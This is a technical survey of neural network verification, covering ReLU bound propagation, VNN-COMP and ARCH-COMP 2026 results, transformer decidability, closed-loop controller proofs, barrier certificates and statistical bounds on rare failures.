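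|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + x − 2·ReLU(x) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

*Branch and bound* repeats this throughout a network. The tool picks a unit whose sign is uncertain, creates one subproblem for each sign and computes limits for both. It discards any subproblem whose limit proves the rule and splits the others again. Once every unit in a subproblem has a fixed sign, the subproblem is linear, and a linear solver finds either a proof or a counterexample. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks, given enough time and exact arithmetic, but in the worst case it has to try every combination of signs.

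The β in the name is a multiplier that the tool uses to apply the assumption behind each split. Suppose a subproblem assumes z ≥ 0, and the current upper limit on the output is −z, where z ranges from −1 to 1. Without the assumption, the upper limit is 1. With it, βz is never negative for any β ≥ 0, so adding βz to −z still gives a valid upper limit. When β = 1, that limit is −z + z = 0.

Other tools use *zonotopes*. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope by a centre and a list of directions. Each point in the set is reached by starting at the centre and moving along every direction by some amount between −1 and 1. In the first example, let x = e, where e is one of these amounts. The two units become e/2 + 1/4 + f/4 and −e/2 + 1/4 + g/4, where f and g are new amounts that account for the approximation. In the sum, e cancels, so y ranges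 from 0 to 1.

### From Reluplex to the competition

Guy Katz and colleagues proved the NP-completeness result in 2017, when they introduced Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from the ReLU of its input, tries to correct the mismatch, and splits the unit into cases only if repeated corrections fail.

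Researchers have tested this kind of verification on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five possible advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One rule is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory must not be "clear of conflict". Rules like this cover a single advisory, so proving them doesn't show that the aircraft will stay apart as they move.

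Ladner and colleagues note that verification originally took from seconds to days per question, and that some attempts never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a time limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the rule in 139 cases and found a violation in 47.

### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP, the main competition for these tools, has run every year since 2020. In 2025, it ranked seven tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, it ranked 13. The regular track had 24 groups of problems with 3,373 questions in total. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool in each group received 100.

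| Place | Tool | Score | Questions solved | Proofs | Violations found | Incorrect or invalid results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59%) | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
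| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Comparing SuperSimple with the winner gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation with adjustable slopes, and never splits the problem into subproblems. It found 85 percent as many violations as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. The two tools also differ in other ways, so splitting may not explain the whole gap.

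Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they left most of the programming to the AI, but it came second with no recorded errors.

The winner's 94 percent overstates how well verification works on demanding problems. Almost a third of the questions are about small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (the numbers set by training), and the top two tools solved all of these. α,β-CROWN solved 63 percent of the questions about a group of image classifiers chosen partly because earlier attempts had timed out.

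The last column of the table includes violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample, so it is not a count of wrong proofs. Agate, a new tool, received 955 such penalties and finished last with a score of 0. Its author attributes this partly to a late bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples.

A wrong proof can also go unnoticed. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they reject a proof only if some tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 questions about small vision transformers, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT received full points, but the questions' creators had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples, and they warn that the remaining questions may not expose unsound tools. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other questions, so its perfect score on the transformer questions is weak evidence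 that its proofs were correct.

The α,β-CROWN team contributed 60 questions, some with hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. Their tool's only incorrect result in the regular track was on one of these.

#### How large a network can be

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 rules for this network, some of which allow changes to a single pixel and others to every pixel. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters, but the same tool solved only 62 percent of the questions about them, partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which created these questions, had removed the easy ones. Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these products less well than they approximate a ReLU.

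The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, but verification is still far from handling deployed language models. The largest models with published weights have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. Each image proof also covers only limited changes to one picture, so a similar proof for a chat model would cover small changes to one prompt, not every conversation.

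### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Most verification methods treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation. A property proved for the mathematical network may therefore not hold for the program that runs it.

A rule for the network y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 might require y to be at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.6 and 1. The rule holds in exact arithmetic, where y equals x. But just above 16,777,216, the usual 32-bit floating-point format can represent only even numbers, so the sum rounds back to 16,777,216 and the program returns 0 for every input in that range.

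Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually small. But in 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs that, because of rounding errors, violated a verifier's robustness claims about a trained network. The order of additions can also change the result, so the same network may give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

This creates a problem for competition judges, who have to decide whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions accepted one if it violated the rule to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem being solved. If a rule allows inputs up to 1, an input of 1.00001 might produce a violation when no permitted input does. One tool could then prove the rule while another reported a counterexample, and both could count as correct.

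In 2026, the organisers required the input to meet the original limits exactly. They then ran the network in a fixed software environment and checked its output:

| Output in the reference run | Does the tool get points? | Does it count against another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the rule exactly | Yes | Yes |
| Misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | Yes | No |
| Misses by more | No, it loses points | No |

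Two tools can therefore still give opposite answers and both receive points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, so other software could give a different result in a borderline case.

A verifier's own calculations also involve rounding, which can make a limit slightly too low. When PyRAT runs on an ordinary processor, it keeps its limits sound despite this rounding. Engineers can account for rounding in the deployed network by proving a stricter rule. If they can show that rounding never changes y by more than 0.01, a sound proof of y ≤ 1.49 also guarantees y ≤ 1.5 in use.

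### What is decidable for transformers

The networks described so far take a fixed number of inputs, but a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, accepts texts of different lengths. It splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and its *attention* mechanism lets the calculation at one position use information from others.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied *encoders*, transformers that read a whole text and return one result, such as "accept" or "reject". They asked whether a checker can decide if an encoder accepts at least one text. Many safety rules can be framed as this question. For example, if an encoder should accept a file only when a value follows every key, the checker has to decide whether the encoder accepts any file in which a key lacks a value.

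| Encoder and texts | Can a checker always decide? |
|---|---|
| Idealised encoder, texts of any length | No |
| The same, but with precision that grows slowly with the length of the text | No |
| Texts of at most n tokens | Yes, NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete |
| Numbers with a fixed number of bits, texts of any length | Yes, but NEXPTIME-hard |

The first result comes from a tiling problem, which asks whether coloured tiles can fill a growing area so that neighbouring tiles match. A text can describe an arrangement of tiles, and an encoder can use attention to check that neighbours match. Tiling problems like this are undecidable because the rows of tiles can record the steps of any computation, so solving them would also solve the halting problem.

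In the third row, the problem's complexity depends on how the limit n is written. In binary, ten digits can express a limit of about a thousand tokens, and each extra digit doubles it. The number of tokens can therefore be exponential in the length of the question, which makes the problem NEXPTIME-complete. If n is written in unary, with one mark per token, a proposed text is no longer than the question, so a checker can verify it in polynomial time, and the problem is NP-complete.

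With a fixed number of bits, an encoder can't distinguish unlimited positions, so its information about position must eventually repeat. This makes the question decidable, but it is NEXPTIME-hard and therefore impractical in the worst case. Deployed models use fixed-width numbers and accept texts of limited length, so the obstacle to verifying them is the amount of computation, not undecidability.

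Sälzer and colleagues left out *decoders*, which generate text one token at a time and read their own output as they go. Earlier work had shown that an idealised encoder combined with a decoder can carry out any computation, so almost every verification question about such models is undecidable. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that idealised *recurrent* networks, which update an internal memory at each step, can simulate any Turing machine, so the same limit applies to them. However, an engineer can verify a recurrent network for a fixed number of steps by copying it once per step and treating the copies as one larger network, much as bounded model checking unrolls a program.

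### What researchers have proved about language models

If a checker can only submit texts to a language model and see the results, any untested text might break the rule being checked. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound proof may therefore require about as many queries as there are possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that verification needs structured sets of inputs, such as all texts that match a given pattern, so that a finite model can represent them.

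A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so a verifier can also work with regions of numbers, as it does for images. VNN-COMP includes tiny text classifiers that are verified this way. Some have to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can disclose that it is one. A separate language model turns the question and many rephrasings of it into points, and the classifier must give the right answer everywhere in the smallest box around those points.

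α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes in the group and found violations in the other 662. Neither result translates directly to text. A violation may be a point that matches no real sentence, and a rephrasing that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the points.

Work on language models themselves has mostly used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The smallest version has 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on the attention in its first layer in about one second per sample, and extends the method to the second layer. The paper tests each layer on five samples. Memory is another constraint. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain that standard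 bound propagation has to fit all the weights and the coefficients of its lines on one GPU. They adapt techniques for training large models to spread this data over several GPUs.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify a different kind of rule, which limits how much two networks can differ. To understand a language model, researchers often train a simpler network to imitate one of its layers, using units with readable labels such as "cultivating a pathogen". An auditor might use these labels to block dangerous requests, but only if the simpler network behaves like the original layer. The rule requires that their outputs never differ by more than some number δ for any input in a region around a given sentence.

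The region has to cover every combination of synonyms. A sentence with ten words and five options for each has almost ten million versions, so Ladner and Althoff enclose the embeddings of each word's synonyms in a convex region. They proved upper limits on δ for GPT-2's layers, but in later layers the limits were so large that the labels might no longer be meaningful. Direct searches also found larger differences in those layers, so the verifier's imprecision doesn't explain the increase. Retraining one of the simpler networks with verification in mind reduced its limit by about 90 percent.

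These proofs cover one layer at a time because the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". For each layer, Ladner and Althoff build a region around the values that altered sentences produce there, but they don't prove that it contains the values for every altered sentence.

When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction of the next token changed in 21 percent of cases. For those sentences, the rule that synonyms leave the prediction unchanged is false, so no sound verifier, however fast, could prove it.

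## Neural networks in a feedback loop, over fixed horizons and unlimited time

When a neural network controls a vehicle, each output affects its next input. A proof about the network alone covers only single decisions, so the vehicle can still crash even if the proof is correct.

Suppose a car is approaching a slower one at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce that speed by at most 5 metres per second every second. Engineers prove that the car's network brakes as hard as possible whenever the gap is under 30 metres. But stopping the approach takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the network starts braking only once the gap is under 30 metres, every decision satisfies the rule and the car still hits the one in front. The crash results from earlier decisions that let the car get too close at that speed.

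Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer call verification of the network alone *open-loop* in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). *Closed-loop* verification covers the network together with the physical system it controls (the *plant*). The network usually reads its sensors at regular intervals and holds its output until the next reading, while the plant keeps changing.

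### Following a set of states through the loop

*Reachability analysis* calculates where the whole system could be after each decision:

1. The tool starts with a set that contains every possible starting state, usually a box with a range for each variable.
2. It calculates limits on the network's outputs over that set, with methods such as bound propagation or zonotopes.
3. It encloses every state the plant could pass through before the next decision. Many tools do this with *Taylor models*, which consist of a polynomial and an interval for its error.
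4. It checks that no state in the enclosure breaks the rule. The states at the end of the period become the starting set for the next round.

If every round passes, the rule holds up to the chosen time limit, or *horizon*. If a round fails, the system may still be safe, because each enclosure is an over-approximation.

An enclosure can overestimate the reachable states by more at each step. Suppose the state is a single number x that starts between −1 and 1. At each step, the network outputs u = −x/2 and the plant adds u to x, so x halves. On the first step, a tool that keeps separate ranges for x and u computes a range of −0.5 to 0.5 for u, and so −1.5 to 1.5 for x + u. After ten steps, x is within about 0.001 of zero, but the computed range extends from about −58 to 58.

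A tool can avoid this error by storing u as a function of x. However, most networks and plants are nonlinear, so some approximation error remains, and each round starts from the previous round's enlarged set. If each round made the set 10 percent too wide and nothing shrank it again, the set would be about 117 times its true width after 50 rounds.

Splitting the starting box into smaller ones reduces the error, but the number of boxes grows quickly. Halving the range of each of 12 variables creates 4,096 boxes.

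### What four tools could prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion. In its 2026 category for neural network controllers, four tools attempted 12 problems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The organisers don't rank the tools.

In one cruise control problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons each chooses a car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. At the start, the car travels at 30 to 30.2 metres per second, and the car in front is 79 to 100 metres ahead and slightly faster. The front car then starts to brake. For the next 5 seconds, the gap must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the rear car covers in 1.4 seconds, or about 52 metres at the start.

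All four tools proved this rule in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds of computing time. The proof covers infinitely many starting states and 50 decisions in a row. But after the last decision, the front car is still travelling at more than 20 metres per second, so the proof doesn't cover what happens if that car brakes to a stop.

The differences between the tools are clearer on the harder problems. In the table, a time means the tool proved the rule, and a dash means the competition report gives no result.

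| Problem and horizon | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 s | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, 1 s | 4 | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor, 5 s | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, standard training, 6 s | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training, 6 s | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
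| Cart-pole, 10 s | 4 | smaller box only | no proof | – |
| Spacecraft docking, 40 s | 4 | no proof | – | no proof |

The fourth tool, immrax, reported results on only five of the problems.

A smaller starting box often makes a proof possible. For the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole, CORA succeeded with a box 40 percent as wide in each variable, which is under 3 percent of the original volume. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor's rule only for a box a hundredth as wide in six variables, which is a trillionth of the original volume.

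No tool solved the docking problem as stated, although simulated runs looked stable. Sasaki and colleagues blame its rule, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft. But JuliaReach verified the same rule after halving the range of starting speeds, so the rule's form can't be the only obstacle. Another, according to the description of CORA's attempt, is that the reachable set "explodes over time".

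In the navigation problem, CORA verified the second controller, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of individual ones, about 180 times faster than the first. Developers who plan to verify a controller can therefore make the proof easier by training it on sets of states.

The tools also found real violations. Three of them showed that the controller of a simulated aeroplane breaks its rule. JuliaReach showed this with a run that starts from the highest value of each variable.

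The results also depend on how the network and the plant interact. In a single-pendulum problem, three tools proved that the controller obeys its rule when it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. But immrax models the output as changing continuously, and under that assumption it found that the same network violates the rule.

None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so they are far smaller than the image classifiers that tools can verify in isolation. The organisers reused the problems from 2025, and the results barely changed apart from some faster times.

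### Proving a permissive policy first

Cruise control should be safe however long the trip lasts. Teuber and colleagues prove safety for unlimited time by treating the physics and the network separately. They first prove that a *control envelope*, a policy that permits many actions in each state, is safe. They then verify that the network always chooses a permitted action.

The physics is modeled in *differential dynamic logic*, in which a formula can contain a program. The program may include choices, tests, loops and differential equations. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every possible run of program α. Cruise control becomes a loop in which the controller picks an acceleration and the cars then move for at most T seconds. The proof is by induction on the number of loop iterations, and it can handle equations of motion with no known exact solution.

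Let d be the gap, v the speed of approach and b the strongest braking. The invariant is essentially 2bd > v², which means the car still has room for an emergency stop. Full braking preserves this invariant. After t seconds, the gap is d − vt + bt²/2 and the speed of approach is v − bt, and substituting these for d and v leaves 2bd − v² unchanged.

Other actions are permitted if the invariant will still hold when the controller next chooses an action. The table uses b = 5, T = 1 second and an approach speed of 20 metres per second.

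| Gap now | Action | Gap after 1 s | Speed after 1 s | Is 10 × gap > speed²? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | speed up by 2 | 49 m | 22 | 490 > 484, so permitted |
| 50 m | keep speed | 30 m | 20 | 300 < 400, so forbidden |
| 50 m | slow down by 2 | 31 m | 18 | 310 < 324, so forbidden |
| 50 m | slow down by 3 | 31.5 m | 17 | 315 > 289, so permitted |

A further condition excludes collisions between one decision and the next. The resulting rule applies to single decisions and requires the network to output a permitted action whenever the invariant holds. Checking this is an open-loop problem, and the network verifier only has to search for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network outputs a forbidden action. Teuber and colleagues prove that if no such state exists, the car controlled by the network is safe for unlimited time.

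The invariant contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, therefore approximates the nonlinear conditions with linear bounds, divides the problem into linear queries and passes them to an ordinary network verifier. The approximation may introduce false counterexamples, so an SMT solver checks each one against the original conditions. The method is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks.

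#### Cruise control without a time limit

One of Teuber and colleagues' cruise-control networks has four layers of 64 ReLU units. N³V showed that the network chose an unsafe action for about 3 percent of inputs, and some of these choices led to crashes. The researchers retrained the network twice, starting some of the practice runs in the unsafe regions. N³V then took 124 seconds to prove the new network safe, except at gaps below 0.08, where a simple emergency brake can take over.

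They also tried four reachability tools on 0.009 percent of the states that N³V had covered. Only one, NNV, proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds. The comparison favours N³V because N³V relies on an invariant that people had already found and proved, while the other tools have to calculate the motion.

Giving NNV the invariant did not solve the problem. NNV can't represent the invariant's curved boundary, so Teuber and colleagues used a slightly smaller region with straight edges. This region leaves out the states closest to danger, and with one choice of settings, NNV classified the original network as safe, although they already knew it could crash.

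The cruise-control example also allows braking of 100 units. If the units are metres and seconds, this is about ten times the acceleration of gravity, so the result demonstrates the method but doesn't certify a realistic car.

#### Aircraft collision avoidance

The main test involved networks that advise pilots to climb or descend. The rule is to avoid a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Each previous advisory has its own network, with six hidden layers of 45 neurons each. Earlier researchers had proved an envelope for this problem in differential dynamic logic.

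Teuber and colleagues considered every encounter with an aircraft in level flight, at relative heights of up to 8,000 feet and between 6 and 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.

| Previous advisory | Result | Unsafe regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0 | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | 0 | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
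| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one unsafe case, the network tells the pilot to climb and then to descend, which causes a near collision 6 seconds later. Teuber and colleagues give a concrete near collision for each of the six unsafe networks. The number of regions doesn't measure how common the danger is, because each region is a part of the input space where the network is linear, and some may be very small. A complete list of the regions is still useful, since developers can retrain the network on them or switch to a backup controller there.

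The two "safe" results have limited scope. The analysis leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict", which means that there is no danger, so a network could issue it wrongly and still pass. When the other aircraft was also climbing or descending, a partial search found near collisions for these two networks as well.

The largest network that Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU units. Their method also needs an envelope that someone has already proved safe, and for many systems nobody has one.

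### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* is a function h that assigns a number to each state and separates reachable states from unsafe ones. If h is at least 0 at the start, can never become negative as the system runs, and is negative at every unsafe state, the system is safe for unlimited time. The set where h ≥ 0 is then an inductive invariant for continuous motion.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, study a version for systems with a control input. In their experiments, the function has to meet two conditions:

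- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state x.
- For every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some permitted control input makes h′ + h ≥ 0, where h′ is the rate at which h changes.

The second condition allows h to fall quickly when it is large, but not to fall at all once it reaches 0. For cruise control, we can use h = 2bd − v², the safety margin from the envelope. Full braking keeps h constant, so h′ = 0 and the condition holds wherever h ≥ 0. If the car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks at rate v, so h′ = −2bv, which is −200 with the earlier numbers. The condition therefore allows the car to keep its speed at a gap of 70 metres, where h is 300, but not at 50 metres, where h is 100.

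These conditions guarantee that a safe input always exists, but a neural network controller may not output one. An engineer still has to verify the controller's outputs or add a shield that overrides the unsafe ones.

#### Learning the certificate

Researchers often can't write down a suitable h for a complicated system, so they train a neural network to represent it. A learner adjusts the network until it meets the conditions at many sample points. A verifier then searches for a state where a condition fails. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and adjusts the network again. If the verifier proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. As with loop invariants proposed by language models, only the verifier has to be sound.

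The check is difficult because the formula contains the network, its gradient and the equations of motion, multiplied together. SMT solvers for nonlinear arithmetic, such as dReal, can handle such formulas but become very slow as the network grows.

Vertovec and colleagues instead divide the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. In each region, they replace the nonlinear expressions with linear upper and lower bounds. If the bounds don't show whether the conditions hold, the tool splits the region across its longest edge and tries again. The table shows their six tests, which they ran on a consumer graphics card from 2016.

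| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | none reported |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | none reported |

The new method was over 300 times faster than dReal in the two cases where both finished. Verifying networks with the same two layers of 64 neurons took from 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes. The system being controlled affects verification time at least as much as the size of the certificate does, because the tool needs many small regions wherever h or the second condition is close to its limit.

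### Limiting the probability of failure

Teuber and colleagues also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The airship flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. Only particular sequences of gusts would expose these actions, and such sequences were extremely rare in simulation.

A worst-case proof has to reject such a controller, however unlikely those gusts are. If engineers know the probabilities of different gusts, they can instead prove an upper limit on the chance of a crash. For this they use a *supermartingale*, a function V of the state whose average value after the next step is never higher than its current value. Suppose V also has these properties:

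- V is never negative.
- V is at most 0.01 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.

Then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 percent. Let q be this chance, and suppose the system stops as soon as it reaches an unsafe state. V ends at 1 or more in the runs that stop and is at least 0 in the rest, so its average is at least q. But the average started at 0.01 or less and can't rise, so q is at most 0.01.

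For example, suppose a robot starts 2 metres from the edge of a cliff. Each second, it moves 1 metre closer with probability 1/11 and 1 metre further away with probability 10/11. Let V be 10⁻ᵏ when the robot is k metres from the edge, so V is 0.01 at the start and 1 at the edge. From distance k, the average next value of V is (1/11) × 10⁻ᵏ⁺¹ + (10/11) × 10⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which equals 10⁻ᵏ, so the average never rises. The robot therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching the edge, even though it may walk forever and its distance from the edge has no upper limit.

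In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train neural networks to serve as V. They also require the system to reach a target, so the average of V must fall by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system gets there. Because V can't go below 0, its average can't keep falling this way forever, so the system must eventually reach its target or an unsafe state.

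The verifier built by Badings and colleagues checks the conditions at points on a grid and covers the states in between by adding a safety margin, which depends on how steeply the function V can change. For a 99.9999 percent guarantee, V can start at 1 but must reach 1,000,000 on unsafe states. A function that steep would need an extremely fine grid.

Badings and colleagues solve this problem by training the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. In an example for a 99.99 percent guarantee, this allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each direction. They also calculate tighter limits on how steeply the networks' outputs can change. With both improvements, they verify controllers with guarantees of up to 99.9999 percent. These guarantees assume that random disturbances follow the distribution in the model.

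The number of state variables remains the main obstacle to verifying larger systems. A grid with 100 points per variable has 10,000 points for two variables but 10²⁴ for the quadrotor's 12. Refining the grid only where necessary helps, but the number of regions can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an "acute need for scalable solutions". It cites work in which Rickard and colleagues replace the solver's check with a statistical guarantee, calculated from the same samples that trained the certificate. This doesn't require a model of the system, but it leaves some chance that the certificate is wrong.

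## What sampled runs can certify

Some systems are too large or too poorly understood for any of the proofs described so far, but engineers can still run them many times. *Statistical model checking* uses these runs to bound the probability that a system breaks a rule. An engineer draws independent runs from a fixed distribution, marks each one as obeying or breaking the rule, and calculates the bound from the number of violations. The calculation uses only these marks, so the system can be a black box with unbounded state.

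### What is random

Let p be the fixed but unknown probability that a single run breaks the rule. It depends on everything that varies between runs, such as users' requests, sensor noise and a language model's random choice of words, so p is undefined until the engineer specifies how each of these varies.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, draw random prompts and always take the model's most likely next token. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, fix one prompt and let the answer vary. A result from one method doesn't carry over to the other, since a model could answer one prompt safely 9,999 times out of 10,000 and fail on the next prompt every time.

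The bound is random because it is calculated from random runs. "95 percent confidence" describes the procedure. If many teams each drew their own sample and calculated an upper bound, at least 95 percent of the bounds would be at or above p, but a team whose bound was too low would have no way to tell.

The runs also have to be independent. A single run of 3,000 steps counts as one run, and an agent that keeps its memory between tasks needs to be reset before each task.

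### Bounds from a fixed number of runs

If each run breaks the rule with probability p, the chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the largest p for which this chance is still 5 percent:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

With 3,000 clean runs, p is at most 0.1 percent. A bound of one in a million needs about 3 million clean runs.

The *Clopper-Pearson bound*, from 1934, extends this to samples with violations. As *Available Guardrails* (2026) defines it, the upper bound after E violations is the probability u at which n runs would produce E or fewer violations only 5 percent of the time. For 3,000 runs:

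| Violations | Share of runs | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.56% |

The standard confidence interval, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, fails when violations are rare. If 30 runs produce no violations, it gives an estimated violation rate of 0 with a margin of error of 0. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies as black boxes, uses the Clopper-Pearson interval for this reason.

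Engineers can use *Hoeffding's inequality*, which gives a simpler formula, to choose the number of runs in advance. The observed share of violations in n runs differs from p by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). To be within 0.01 of p with 95 percent confidence, n must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), which is 18,445 runs. An error of 0.001 requires a hundred times as many. The bound is loose when violations are rare, because it doesn't take into account how few were observed. After 18,445 runs without a violation, it gives an upper limit on p of about 1 percent, while the zero-violation formula gives 0.016 percent.

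A system that meets its target can still fail to get a certificate. If the target failure probability is 0.1 percent and the true probability is half that, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is only 22 percent. *Available Guardrails* uses this calculation to predict how likely certification is to succeed with a given number of samples.

### Stopping early with Wald's test

The bounds above require the engineer to fix n in advance. An engineer who instead checks after every run and stops once the bound reaches 0.1 percent could stop at about 3,000 runs with no violations, at about 4,740 runs with one violation, and so on. The extra chances to stop raise the risk of a false certificate above 5 percent.

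Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, allows a check after every run. The engineer chooses an acceptable violation probability p₀ and an unacceptable one p₁. After n runs with k violations, the test calculates how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does:

R = (p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − k)

Let α be the tolerated chance of rejecting a system whose violation probability is p₀, and β the tolerated chance of accepting one whose violation probability is p₁. The engineer rejects the system once R ≥ (1 − β)/α, accepts it once R ≤ β/(1 − α), and otherwise draws another run. These thresholds keep the two error rates close to α and β.

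With α = β = 0.05, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. If p₀ is 0.01 percent and p₁ is 0.1 percent, each clean run lowers R slightly, and the test accepts after 3,270 runs if all of them are clean. A violation multiplies R by 10, which takes about 2,560 more clean runs to offset. Two violations in the first 1,800 runs lead to rejection. A fixed-sample test with the same error rates would need about 6,300 runs. If p lies between p₀ and p₁, Wald's test can take much longer and may either accept or reject.

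### From one run to many

Even if the chance of a violation is at most 0.1 percent per run, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent runs can be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the 1,000-run chance is at most 5 percent, an engineer needs about 58,000 runs without a violation.

Widely used systems need far lower failure probabilities. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that affects one message in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day.

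### Estimating rare violations

*Importance sampling* makes violations more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a system breaks its rule only if it makes three independent slips in a row, each with probability 1/100, so the probability p of a violation is one in a million. An engineer simulates a version that slips half the time, and on average one run in eight breaks the rule. The engineer weights each violation by the ratio of its probability in the real system to its probability in the simulation, which is (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 in a million. The expected average over all runs is then 1/8 × 8 in a million, which equals p.

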